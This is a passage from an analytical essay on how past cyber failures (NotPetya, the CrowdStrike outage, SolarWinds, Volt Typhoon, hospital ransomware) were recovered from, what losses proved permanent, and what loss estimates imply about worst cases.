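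They compared these firms with others that had no such connection, using a method called difference-in-differences:

Y_ijt = α + β·(Post_t × Affected_i) + ξ_i + η_jt + ε_ijt

Y is the profitability of firm i in year t, measured as earnings before interest and taxes divided by total assets. Post equals 1 in 2017 and 2018 and 0 in the three years before. Affected equals 1 if the firm was a customer of one of the eight. The term ξ controls for permanent differences between firms, and η controls for whatever happened that year to all firms in peer group j, which are of similar size and in the same industry and country. The error term is ε. The coefficient β is the extra change in profitability among affected customers after the attack. If two American makers of medical equipment are about the same size and only one ships with Maersk, β measures how much worse that one did after the attack.

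Profitability fell by an estimated 1.3 percentage points among customers of the eight companies, or about a quarter of the median firm's profitability. Crosignani and colleagues conservatively estimate that these customers lost $7.3 billion in profits, about four times the $1.8 billion in losses that the eight companies themselves had reported.

The multiple of four is uncertain. The standard error on β is 0.006, so the data fit a fall of anything from about 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points. The comparison could also overstate the loss to the economy as a whole. If unaffected competitors picked up sales that affected customers lost, part of the gap between the two groups is a transfer rather than a loss. The comparison could instead understate the loss, because some of the comparison firms may have bought from private companies that were hit and never disclosed it, although Crosignani and colleagues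 think this unlikely.

Even with those doubts, the study is good evidence about where the damage stopped. It found no significant effect on the hit firms' suppliers, who could still deliver or sell to somebody else, or on the customers' own customers. Affected customers used their cash and drew on bank credit lines to keep up investment and employment. Those with five or more suppliers in the same industry as the supplier that was hit saw no fall in profits. The losses were concentrated among customers with fewer alternatives. After the attack, affected customers were more likely to find new suppliers and drop the old ones.

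### Luck and the missing four weeks

People often cite Maersk as a company saved by chance because of the power cut. The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the Most Devastating Cyber Attack in History* says that with all its domain controllers corrupted and no backups, Maersk "literally had no means of recovering." Powell similarly recalled having nothing to restart the network with.

But Banks, who was there, said the surviving drive saved "as much as four weeks", which suggests that Maersk would have recovered without it, only more slowly. The rest of the evidence is consistent with that. Maersk's other backups had survived, and its new PCs didn't depend on the drive for their software. Without the drive, technicians would presumably have had to recreate accounts and permissions for the whole company from personnel records and memory, which would have been arduous but possible. Banks gave his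 estimate eight years later, and nobody can test it.

Maersk could probably have afforded another four weeks of delay. Crosignani and colleagues list its assets at $68.84 billion, so a loss of $300 million was about 0.4 percent of them. Even if the delay had tripled the loss, it would have been only 1.3 percent. Keeping the business going by hand would have been harder. Banks's staff were already working 20-hour days, and it's doubtful that they could have moved 80 percent of the usual volume for another month. More customers would have left. The power cut probably shortened Maersk's recovery and reduced its cost, but the company would very likely have survived without it. Maersk was careless not to keep an offline copy, which would have cost almost nothing compared with four weeks of disruption.

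Maersk was also fortunate that it could recover with the help of outside engineers, networks and shops that NotPetya had not affected. When Banks telephoned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, on the day of the attack, Nadella told him that he was not the first to call about it. Estimates of how many companies NotPetya hit range from Powell's 600 to Banks's 7,000, and even 7,000 would have left most of the world's technicians free to help. If an attack had wiped tens of millions of computers, as in Weaver and Paxson's worst case, Maersk would have been competing with nearly every other large company for the same engineers and laptops.

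## Recovery with and without an opponent, in the CrowdStrike outage and SolarWinds

As far as anyone has reported, the people who released NotPetya did nothing to hinder Maersk while it rebuilt. Two other failures show that repair is much harder when somebody is working against it. Like NotPetya, both arrived inside an update to software that customers trusted. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed millions of its customers' computers, and nobody opposed the repair. In 2020 Russian spies hid a backdoor in an update from SolarWinds, a company whose software manages computer networks, and the victims had to remove intruders who could watch them do it.

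### How one file stopped 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's Falcon program looks for signs of attack on each computer that runs it. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and hardware for every other program. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that security companies want their software in the kernel because from there it can observe the whole system, start before malicious code that loads early, and resist attackers who have administrator rights.

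The drawback is that if kernel code tries to read memory it has no access to, Windows halts the whole machine, because the rest of the system may no longer be sound. When an ordinary program does the same, Windows closes only that program. Part of Falcon ran in the kernel and loaded early in startup, which stopped attackers from switching it off. It also meant that an affected computer crashed, restarted and crashed again, usually before its owners could log in and switch Falcon off or a corrected file could arrive.

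CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update to Falcon. New versions of the program went first to CrowdStrike's own machines, then to volunteers, then to everybody, and cautious customers could stay a version or two behind. Files with new detection rules, one of which caused the outage, went out much more often so that Falcon could keep up with new attacks, and customers had no such control over them.

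A feature introduced in February 2024 used rules with 21 fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for months because the last field of every rule held a wildcard, which matches any value, and the program never looked up the missing one. On 19 July a new rule required a specific value in that field. Falcon read past the end of its list of 20 values into invalid memory, and Windows crashed.

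CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) lists the checks that could have caught the mismatch. Nobody compared the number of fields with the number of values when building the program, and the program didn't check the length of its list before reading from it. All 12 automated test cases used a wildcard in the last field. A separate program, the validator, inspected each new file before release, but CrowdStrike had built it on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values. CrowdStrike did not test the new rule in Falcon itself or release the file in stages.

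CrowdStrike had many checks, but they weren't independent. The validator took its number from the same mistaken definition as the rule, so it couldn't catch the mistake. Maersk's 150 synchronised directory servers had the same weakness. A staged release would have limited the damage even if nobody had anticipated the error. If CrowdStrike had started with one percent of the machines and waited to see what happened, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of millions.

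CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), Microsoft estimated that the file had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than one percent of the total. Slammer infected less than a hundredth as many machines. It had to find vulnerable machines, whereas Falcon customers' computers were already connected to CrowdStrike to receive new rules.

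The failure didn't affect Macs, Linux machines, or Windows computers that were switched off or offline during those 78 minutes. The timing was lucky for the Americas, where it was night and many office computers would have been off. The most important limit was that most Windows machines didn't run Falcon, but those that did often belonged to large organisations. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) found that the outage hit a quarter of the 500 largest American companies (the Fortune 500), including every airline on the list.

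### A repair that nobody fought

Withdrawing the file prevented further crashes but didn't help most of the machines already caught in the loop, which someone had to fix in person. The instructions in Microsoft's *KB5042421* were to start the computer in safe mode, which loads only the essentials, find the CrowdStrike folder, delete any file whose name began with C-00000291, and restart. Some customers got machines working by restarting them several times, presumably because the corrected file sometimes arrived before the crash.

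Disk encryption made this harder. Many companies encrypt their computers' disks so that a thief can't read them, and a technician starting such a machine in safe mode may have to type a long recovery key. According to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*, some organisations couldn't easily get their keys because of the outage. Maersk had a similar problem when it lost the index to its backups. On 20 July, CrowdStrike published a way around the key prompt that left the encryption intact.

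If each machine took 15 minutes to repair, all 8.5 million would take about 2.1 million hours, or roughly a thousand years of full-time work for one person. The repair was possible because thousands of organisations could work at the same time from the same short instructions. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told Congress that automated techniques were available from 22 July (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025).

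More than 97 percent of Falcon's Windows installations were online by 25 July, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* (2024), and about 99 percent by 29 July. That share normally varies by about one percent from week to week, so the repair was practically complete by 29 July. The 97 percent figure overstates how many of the crashed machines had recovered, because it also counts installations that never crashed. If half had crashed, for instance, about 6 percent of those would still have been offline. InformationWeek's *CrowdStrike Aftermath* reported that Delta Air Lines was still disrupted five days after the outage.

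Estimates of the outage's cost differ by about a factor of three. Parametrix, which insures companies against failures of online services, put the direct loss to the Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Guidewire's *The Financial Impact of the CrowdStrike Global IT Outage* used the company's Cyence model to estimate losses from interrupted business at $1 billion to $3 billion, with a best estimate of $1.7 billion. Oddly, the larger figure covers only 500 companies. Both estimates came out within days, before companies had reported their own losses. Delta later put its loss at about $500 million, nearly a third of Guidewire's best estimate for everyone, so $1.7 billion looks low.

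Estimates of what insurers would pay are closer together. Parametrix expected them to cover no more than 10 to 20 percent of its total, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024), by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, estimates $300 million to $1 billion and concludes that most insurers would not suffer a material loss.

In Communications of the ACM's *How CrowdStrike Stopped Everything*, security executive Trevor Horwitz points out that some financial transactions went unrecorded during the outage. Backups could not restore those records because they were never made.

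Criminals did exploit the confusion by posing as technical support in emails, but they wanted passwords and had no interest in keeping the computers broken. The faulty file didn't change while people worked to remove it. Once a technician had deleted it from a machine, that machine was fixed, so each repair brought a company closer to full recovery.

The industry was quicker to repair the CrowdStrike outage than to learn from an earlier one. At the hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell recalled that a faulty update from Symantec, another security company, had crashed Windows computers in 2007. Symantec responded by releasing updates in stages, adding a way to roll them back automatically, and moving code out of the kernel. Seventeen years later, CrowdStrike still released its rules to everybody at once and changed that only after its own outage.

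### The backdoor in SolarWinds' software

Staged releases would probably not have stopped the attack on SolarWinds, because its victims' computers kept working normally. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) dates the first intrusion into the company to as early as January 2019 and names Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service as the attacker. Russia denied it. SolarWinds' main product, Orion, monitored networks for companies and much of the US government, so an Orion server could typically see much of the network around it.

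The spies attacked Orion's build process, the automated step that turns the code programmers write into the program customers install. They left the programmers' own copy of the code alone, since somebody might have noticed a change there. In January 2021 CrowdStrike, which SolarWinds had hired to investigate, published an analysis of the spies' tool, Sunspot, which ran on the machine that built Orion. When a build began, Sunspot replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, then restored the original afterwards. Before making the swap, it checked that the original was the version the spies had prepared for, because a mismatch could have caused an error that alerted the programmers.

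SolarWinds then signed the finished program with its own digital certificate, as it did with every release. A signature proves that a program came from the vendor and that nobody has altered it since signing. It could not reveal an earlier alteration, so updates containing the backdoor passed customers' signature checks.

According to SolarWinds' timeline, the spies used harmless changes in the autumn of 2019 to test whether they could insert code, and the first update with the backdoor reached customers in March 2020. Once installed, the backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks before contacting its operators, and it disguised its messages as ordinary Orion traffic.

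SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, according to GAO's *SolarWinds cyberattack demands significant federal and private sector response*. The spies went further into fewer than 100 of them, about half of one percent, according to SolarWinds' figure in Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*. The same article counts nine federal agencies among the campaign's victims. The campaign also reached beyond SolarWinds' customers. In January 2021 Brandon Wales, acting head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said that about 30 percent of the known victims had no direct connection with SolarWinds.

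The backdoor had been in customers' networks for more than eight months when the security firm FireEye, itself a victim, exposed it in December 2020. FireEye's staff had noticed that somebody had registered a second phone to approve logins on an employee's account, asked the employee, and learned that it wasn't his. The US Justice Department had already seen strange traffic from one of its Orion servers in May 2020, as *Wired* reported in 2023, but neither the department nor the companies it consulted found the cause.

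### Evicting someone who can watch

On 13 December 2020 CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect Orion or switch it off by noon the next day. FireEye, Microsoft and the domain company GoDaddy also took over the web address that the backdoor contacted and used it to shut down many copies of the backdoor. WannaCry's spread had ended in a similar way, but the effect here was weaker because the spies had already set up other ways into some networks. FireEye warned that shutting down the backdoor would not remove the spies from those networks.

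Some of those other ways in were hard to close. When an employee logs in to an online service, the employer's login server may send the service a signed confirmation of the employee's identity. At some victims, the spies stole the signing key and could then forge a confirmation for anybody. Changing passwords or requiring a second proof of identity would not stop them, so victims had to replace the key.

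They also had to do it without alerting the spies, who could open another way in if they learned that one was about to close. CISA warned that the spies were reading the email of technical staff, including incident responders, and advised victims to discuss their plans through separate channels. For the worst cases, CISA's May 2021 guidance called for a coordinated eviction, during which an agency would have to keep its network off the Internet for three to five days.

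Evicting an intruder is much less forgiving than repairing a crash. Suppose an intruder has five independent ways in and the defenders have a 90 percent chance of finding each one. Their chance of finding all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. If they miss even one, the intruder is still inside and can reopen the others. Repairs after the CrowdStrike outage didn't have this problem, because each repaired computer worked even if others were still down.

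Defenders also can't be sure which backups are clean, because the intruder might have been inside for months before anyone knew. They can't report a figure like CrowdStrike's 99 percent recovery, because an undetected intruder and an absent one look the same in the statistics. When GAO published its audit in January 2022, House oversight committee chair Carolyn Maloney still saw "significant gaps" in the government's ability to respond to advanced attacks (House Committee on Oversight and Reform, *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response*, 2022).

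### Why SolarWinds wasn't worse

For most of 2020 the Russian service could potentially have run code of its choosing, including a wiper, on network management servers at thousands of organisations. Attackers had used the same sort of access, through M.E.Doc's updates, to deliver NotPetya three years earlier. The highest estimate is that NotPetya hit 7,000 companies, well under half the 18,000 organisations that received the Orion backdoor. The Russian service could not have attacked all 18,000, because some may never have installed the update and others ran Orion on servers that couldn't reach the Internet. It could still have done enormous damage, but it chose to use its access to read email.

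It's hard to credit any defence with this. Signature checks, antivirus programs and the government's own monitoring had all missed the backdoor. The spies removed their code from SolarWinds' build process in June 2020, six months before anyone caught them, presumably because they had all the access they wanted. They could also permanently shut down the backdoor in networks that didn't interest them.

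Defenders deserve some indirect credit. Every additional network the Russians entered gave another security team a chance to notice them and throw them out, which gave them reason to be careful. If nobody had been looking, they might have entered many more. But the risk of being noticed restrains an attacker only while they need to stay hidden, and one who plans to destroy everything at a set time needs to stay hidden only until then.

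The theft was permanent, as thefts of data are, and nobody outside the Russian government knows exactly what it read.

### The subversive trilemma

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that covert cyber operations tend to achieve less than people fear because they depend on subversion, which means secretly exploiting the victim's own systems and turning them against the victim. The victim may discover the intrusion or change something in the systems at any time. The attacker therefore faces a trade-off between speed (how soon the operation produces its effect), intensity (how large the effect is) and control (how well the attacker can determine what happens and to whom). Improving one usually makes at least one of the others worse. An attacker in a hurry has less time to study the target and makes mistakes, while a larger effect involves more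 systems, some of which will behave unexpectedly.

Maschmeyer tested this on five major disruptive operations against Ukraine and concluded that the trilemma had limited the strategic value of all five. NotPetya fits the trilemma well because it was very intense but escaped its creators' control.

SolarWinds fits the trilemma in some ways. The operation was slow, with more than a year between the first intrusion and the first poisoned update. It was also tightly controlled, and its effects on each victim's operations were mild. The theory predicts this combination for an attacker who puts control first. But SolarWinds is a rather weak test, because the spies never tried to cause major disruption. Nobody knows how a wiper sent through Orion would have turned out. The trilemma implies that the attackers would have struggled to control it, and NotPetya suggests the same, but an attack that is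 hard to control can still do serious damage, as NotPetya did to Maersk.

Maschmeyer asks whether cyber operations are useful to the states that run them, but an operation that is useless to the state behind it can still be catastrophic for everyone else. The trilemma protects potential victims to the extent that attackers value control. An attacker who is reckless or simply wants to break things can give up control for more intensity.

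Another criticism concerns what Maschmeyer measures. Richard Harknett and Max Smeets had argued in *Cyber Campaigns and Strategic Outcomes* (2020) that states gain from the accumulated effect of many small operations, so judging each one alone misses that effect. On this view, SolarWinds was quite intense, but its effect was knowledge gained over months rather than machines broken in a day. Maschmeyer would presumably answer that the slow pace is the trade-off his theory predicts. The two sides are partly answering different questions, and Maschmeyer's is more relevant to a study of sudden disasters.

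The attack on Viasat may fit the trade-off too. In February 2022 Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of the company's satellite modems about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine. The attack was well timed and had a considerable effect, but it also cut off remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, which the hackers probably hadn't intended, and outsiders don't know how long they had prepared. A more serious doubt is that the trade-off could change. It applies to attackers with a given level of skill and staff, and anything that makes unfamiliar systems easier to study should let attackers have more speed, effect and control at once.

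### Access held in reserve

Representative Mark Green told the House Committee on Homeland Security hearing that Jen Easterly, who led CISA at the time of the CrowdStrike outage, had called it "a dress rehearsal for what China may want to do with us." She may have been thinking of Volt Typhoon, the name Microsoft gave in 2023 to hackers working for the Chinese state who had broken into American infrastructure. In February 2024 CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI reported that the group had entered the networks of organisations in communications, energy, transport and water, and had been in some of them for at least five years.

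Spies normally look for secrets, and a water company has few that a foreign government would want. The agencies concluded with high confidence that the hackers were pre-positioning, which means gaining access now to disrupt services later, perhaps during a war or crisis. The hackers mostly used tools already on their victims' computers and logged in with real accounts, so security programs had little malicious code to find. The Chinese government has denied responsibility.

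To turn off the water, hackers with access to a utility's office network would still have to reach the equipment that runs the pumps. They would also have to understand it well enough to do lasting harm, and utilities can often fall back on manual operation. Maschmeyer's theory suggests that some of these attacks would fail or achieve little. But five years gives attackers a long time to do the preparation they need according to the trilemma.

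Nobody has reported an American blackout or water shortage caused by Volt Typhoon. This could be because the hackers can't damage power and water systems, in which case years without damage are evidence that those systems are safe. But the hackers may be able to cause damage and be waiting for a crisis. In that case, the lack of damage so far means only that the crisis hasn't come, and all the attacks could happen in the same week. The hackers might also interfere with repairs, at a time when victims everywhere needed the kind of technicians and spare parts that rescued Maersk.

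Limits on damage should be judged by whether they would still hold if the attacker changed his mind. A Mac could not run CrowdStrike's faulty Windows file, whatever anyone intended, and a wiper cannot reach an offline backup until someone connects it. These limits are part of the system, so engineers can inspect and test them before they are needed. The Orion customers who kept their data in 2020 were relying on a decision made in Moscow, which they didn't know about and could not have checked.

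Limits that depend on an attacker's restraint still have value. Governments can strengthen them by threatening retaliation, and most have lasted for decades. But they can disappear overnight without any change in the technology, which engineering limits rarely do. Premise 3 holds that identifiable limits have kept cyber failures survivable, and SolarWinds and Volt Typhoon suggest that some of the most important were attackers' decisions not to do more damage.

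## Harm from cyber failures that could not be undone

People often haven't recovered everything they lost in cyber failures. Hospital patients have died during attacks, and thieves hold copies of medical files that nobody can retrieve. Premise 3 requires only that people could still repair and learn afterward, so it allows for such losses. They matter to the comparison with AI because recovery can look complete once the computers are running again, even if people were harmed in the meantime.

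### Ukraine's grid and Hurricane Ida

Johansmeyer makes the best-known case that cyber damage is mostly temporary. He argues that a disaster's reach matters far less than how reversible it is, and his main example compares the Russian attack on Ukraine's grid in December 2015 with Hurricane Ida. The attack cut power to 230,000 people for up to six hours, a loss of at most 1.4 million person-hours of electricity. The hurricane cut power to 1.1 million people for more than a week, a loss of at least 185 million person-hours, or more than 130 times as many.

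His figures for Ida vary, but the differences don't affect the argument. *Is the Fear of Cyberwar Worse Than Cyberwar Itself?* (Johansmeyer, 2023) gives 430,000 households, which is the same 1.1 million people at about 2.5 per household. *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) says over a million households were without power for more than a week, but also that nearly half were still without it a week later, so the million is probably the number that lost power at first.

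Power returned quickly in Ukraine because the hackers had cut it by opening switches, which left the lines and transformers intact. These switches, called circuit breakers, connect or disconnect parts of a grid, and operators usually control them from a distant computer. The hackers took over those computers at three regional companies and opened breakers at about 30 substations. Technicians drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. The hackers had also tried to hinder the recovery by wiping computers and ruining the devices that carried commands to the substations. Repairing the control systems therefore took much longer than the six hours customers waited for electricity, and the companies had to run parts of their networks manually for months.

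The speed of repair seems to depend more on the materials and labour each repair needs than on the number of places that need repair. Johansmeyer thinks repair is faster after cyberattacks partly because the work is concentrated in fewer places, but the CrowdStrike outage left millions of computers to repair, compared with about 53,000 poles, transformers and spans of wire after Hurricane Ida. A technician could fix each computer in minutes without new parts, whereas each broken pole needed a crew, a truck and a new pole.

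It's also somewhat unfair to compare an attack on three companies with one of the worst storms in Louisiana's history. *Lights Out* offers a fairer comparison from the war in Ukraine. In April 2022, a Russian cyberattack that could have cut power to two million people failed. That November, conventional attacks left 4.5 million without power. The same attacker achieved much more with missiles than with malicious code, which supports Johansmeyer's argument.

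### When code breaks machines

Cyber damage is easy to reverse only if it leaves equipment intact, and a few attacks have damaged or destroyed it. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, changed the speed of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium while showing their operators normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that the worm destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them within months. In 2014 Germany's federal cybersecurity office reported that hackers had kept a steelworks from shutting down a blast furnace properly, which caused massive damage.

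Johansmeyer calls such damage scarce, and the record is consistent with that, but it is possible on a power grid. In a 2007 test, the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by opening and closing its breakers out of step with the grid. Most of the transformers that Ida destroyed were presumably the small, pole-mounted kind, which utilities keep in stock. The largest ones are built to order and can take more than a year to replace, so if hackers destroyed dozens of them, the blackout could last longer than Ida's.

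Attackers have also tried to make manual repair dangerous to equipment. In December 2016 hackers cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. Joe Slowik of the security company Dragos argued in 2019 that they had also tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment when the current becomes dangerous. If that had worked, engineers restoring power by hand might have damaged their own equipment. The attempt failed because of mistakes in the hackers' code.

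The malware of April 2022 was also meant to slow restoration. Johansmeyer calls this an innovation, though the hackers of 2015 had already done something similar. He doubts that a successful attack would have caused a blackout of a week or more. That seems right for an attack that only wipes computers, but we can't tell from his comparison with Ida how long a blackout would last if the attack also broke machinery.

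### Deaths in hospitals

Lewis wrote in August 2020 that nobody had ever died from a cyberattack. The next month, ransomware disabled systems at a hospital in Düsseldorf, and an ambulance had to take a critically ill woman to another city, where she died. News reports called her the first person killed by a cyberattack, but prosecutors concluded that the delay in her treatment had probably not been decisive because she was already so ill.

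The link is stronger in a later British case, the June 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, which tests blood for London hospitals. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites 170 reported incidents of patient harm and one confirmed death. King's College Hospital said in 2025 that its investigation found that several factors contributed to the death, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. In the United States, a lawsuit over the death of a baby born during an attack ended in a settlement, which doesn't establish the cause.

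Counting individual cases will miss many deaths, because a doctor usually can't tell whether a very sick patient would have lived if the computers had worked, but statistics can help. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) studied ransomware attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 using claims from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. An earlier working paper version (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) counted 74 attacks on 163 hospitals.

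They focused on patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, because a hospital under attack may turn away some new patients, which changes who is being treated. They compared these patients with those whose stays had ended in the five weeks before the attack. The first group would be sicker even without an attack, because the sickest patients stay longest, so the researchers made the same comparison over the same dates at similar hospitals elsewhere in the state. The first group's death rate was 2.8 percentage points higher than the second's at those hospitals, and 4.0 points higher at the attacked hospitals.

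The difference between the two gaps, about 1.2 percentage points, is the estimated effect of an attack. The estimate was 1.27 points after Neprash and colleagues adjusted for factors such as age and illness, and 1.40 when they instead used hospitals attacked later as the comparison. About 3.7 percent of patients died in hospital on average, so these estimates amount to increases of 34 to 38 percent. An attack would cause about 13 more deaths in hospital per 1,000 such patients.

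The estimate has a standard error of 0.44 points, so the data are consistent with an increase of anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.1 points. The working paper, which used a broader set of comparison hospitals, estimated an increase of only 0.77 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It also found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days. Some attacks may have hastened deaths that would have happened within weeks anyway, or deaths over 30 days may vary too much for a small increase to show up. The study leaves out younger patients and those in private Medicare plans.

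Straw and colleagues report that Neprash's team estimated 69 to 76 ransomware deaths among Medicare patients, or about one a month. *Lights Out* attributes more than 80 deaths to Hurricane Ida, which Johansmeyer uses as an example of how much worse natural disasters are. The two figures are surprisingly close, though the first is a statistical estimate and the second is a count. Deaths from ransomware are harder to notice because they happen one at a time in different hospitals. Lewis's claim was probably already false when he made it, though no attack has come near the mass casualties in his definition of a catastrophe.

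The hospitals themselves recovered quickly. In the working paper, the number of patients they treated fell by 17 to 25 percent in the first week of an attack and returned to normal within two to three weeks. By that measure, the damage was completely reversible.

Delay can also permanently harm patients who survive. Straw and colleagues describe five cancer patients in Ireland whose radiotherapy stopped during a 2021 cyberattack on the health service. Radiotherapy is given in a series of doses, and tumour cells can multiply during a gap, so restoring the machine a few weeks later doesn't return the patient to their earlier condition.

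Much less is known about how the CrowdStrike outage affected patients. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, or 34 percent, based on repeated checks of whether their systems responded over the Internet. Of 1,098 affected services, 239 dealt directly with patients, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8 percent were down for more than 48.

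The researchers measured outages rather than harm. A service that appeared to be down from outside might still have worked inside the hospital, and more than half of the affected services were unrelated to patients or had an unknown purpose. It is impossible to estimate the number of deaths from these figures or to conclude that there were none.

### Records that thieves keep

In 2024 ransomware hit Change Healthcare, which processes health insurance claims in the United States. *New study reveals overpayments and underparticipation in federal relief program* (McDill, 2025) reports that the attack exposed the health information of more than 190 million people, over half the country's population. It also left hospitals and clinics unable to submit claims or receive payment. The company could rebuild its payment system. Its owner, UnitedHealth, paid a $22 million ransom, but a second criminal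 group then claimed to have the data and demanded more.

Stolen data can do lasting harm when it can't be replaced. A bank can cancel a stolen card number in minutes, but a patient can't change a leaked diagnosis. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen records on 21.5 million people, mostly from background checks for security clearances. The forms covered relatives, foreign contacts, debts and mental health treatment, and the hackers also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints. The government can't reissue fingerprints or personal histories as it can passwords, so a foreign spy service could still use the files decades later to identify or blackmail people.

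The government went on vetting and employing people after the theft, so the institution recovered. The people in the files had less power to limit the damage. Straw and colleagues mention Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company. A hacker stole its patients' therapy notes and blackmailed the patients individually, which contributed to one suicide. In Pennsylvania, criminals stole nude photographs of breast cancer patients from a hospital network and published them.

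### Companies that lost data or closed

Even a company that survives may never get all its data back. FedEx was large enough to absorb the loss from NotPetya, but it warned in its July 2017 annual report that its subsidiary TNT might not be able to restore every affected system or recover all the critical business data the malware had encrypted.

In June 2023, ransomware hit KNP Logistics, a British transport group that included the 158-year-old haulier Knights of Old. The group went into administration that September, with the loss of about 730 jobs. The administrators said the attack had damaged its financial records and kept it from raising money it urgently needed. They also cited difficult market conditions, so the attack may have brought down a company that was already in trouble. They sold one subsidiary, which saved about 170 jobs, and KNP's customers could hire other hauliers.

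Nobody knows how common such closures are. No known study supports the often-repeated claim that 60 percent of small companies close within six months of a cyberattack. Large companies rarely fail this way, probably because they have more cash and can borrow while they rebuild.

### How the fallbacks work, and where they are weakening

Cyber failures have mostly been survivable. Their permanent losses stayed small partly because few attacks broke anything physical, and partly because people could do some of the work without computers or get it done somewhere else. Ukraine's technicians could close breakers by hand, and a hospital under attack can send ambulances to nearby hospitals. In the working paper, nearby hospitals absorbed almost all the emergency patients that attacked hospitals could not treat. Neprash and colleagues found no significant increase in deaths among patients already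 in those nearby hospitals.

Neighbouring hospitals still came under strain. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) studied two emergency departments near a health system that was under attack for a month. Their visits rose from 6,114 before the attack to 7,039 during it, waits grew longer, and more patients left without being seen. Straw and colleagues also cite a study of people who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital and went to hospitals near one under attack. The share who survived with good brain function fell from 40 percent to 4.5 percent. The second figure may rest on very few patients, since one survivor in 22 would produce it, but a few minutes' delay matters most for patients like these.

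Rural hospitals have less of this protection. Attacks may affect them more seriously than urban hospitals because their patients are often older and in poorer health, according to a University of Minnesota research brief on 43 rural and 117 urban hospitals. Straw and colleagues report that the nearest unaffected hospital was four to seven times as far away for rural hospitals as for urban ones. Sending patients elsewhere also works only if other hospitals are unaffected. Ransomware usually hits one hospital or group at a time, whereas the CrowdStrike outage disrupted, on the same morning, about a third of the hospitals Tully and colleagues monitored. If those systems had stayed down for weeks, many hospitals would have had no working neighbour with room for their patients.

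Working by hand is getting harder as well. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that hospitals spend an average of more than 24 days on emergency procedures after a successful attack. Paper is tolerable for an afternoon, but over several weeks staff have to work without checks that computers normally do. Straw and colleagues describe intensive care units that rely on software to calculate doses, and cancer doctors who had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory. At some hospitals the call alarms failed, so nurses gave patients bells and whistles.

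Electricity companies face a similar problem. Automation lets a utility run more substations with fewer people, but closing breakers by hand requires people who can reach them and know what to do. Maintaining a manual fallback costs money every year and helps only in rare emergencies, so managers always have a reason to let it lapse. An organisation may find out only when its computers fail that it can no longer work without them.

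## What the record of losses says about the worst case

No cyber failure has yet cost as much as the worst natural disasters. Something about computers or economies may stop losses from growing past a certain size. Or the worst event may not have happened yet, just as a gambler can easily throw two dice twenty times without a double six. The record of past losses could look much the same in either case, but only a limit on losses would justify confidence about the next one.

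### The case for a ceiling

In April 2024 Johansmeyer put the combined cost of the 21 cyber catastrophes he counted since 1998 at $310.4 billion, roughly the cost of the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan. Natural disasters cost about $4.3 trillion between 1998 and 2021, nearly 14 times as much in a slightly shorter period. He thinks fast repair puts an upper limit on what a cyber failure can cost.

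In a later article, Johansmeyer raises the total to $326.4 billion through 2024 by adjusting for inflation and adding four events: the CrowdStrike outage, the attack on Change Healthcare, an attack on the car-dealer software supplier CDK, and a mass theft of data through the file transfer program MOVEit. He gives their combined cost as $810 billion in one place, presumably a misprint of the $8–10 billion he gives in another, and as $5.7 billion in a third. The $5.7 billion is probably also a mistake, because his separate estimates for the four events add up to about $6.7 billion. Adding $6.7 billion to the earlier total, after raising that total by his 3 percent for inflation, gives exactly $326.4 billion.

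In January 2026 Johansmeyer put the total losses from cyber catastrophes since 1998 at about $350 billion, which is close to $326.4 billion adjusted for two more years of 3 percent inflation. His figure of $635.8 billion for natural disasters in 2024 looks too high, since the reinsurer Munich Re put that year's losses at about $320 billion. Even on the lower figure, one year of natural disasters cost nearly as much as all those cyber catastrophes combined.

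The oldest estimates are the weakest. Nearly $120 billion of the total comes from 2003 alone, and Johansmeyer calls the estimates for the early years debatable. The Congressional Research Service warned in 2004 that the methods behind such estimates were basically anecdotal. Recent estimates also vary. Johansmeyer puts WannaCry at $4 billion, while the American Academy of Actuaries' article cites an estimate of $8 billion.

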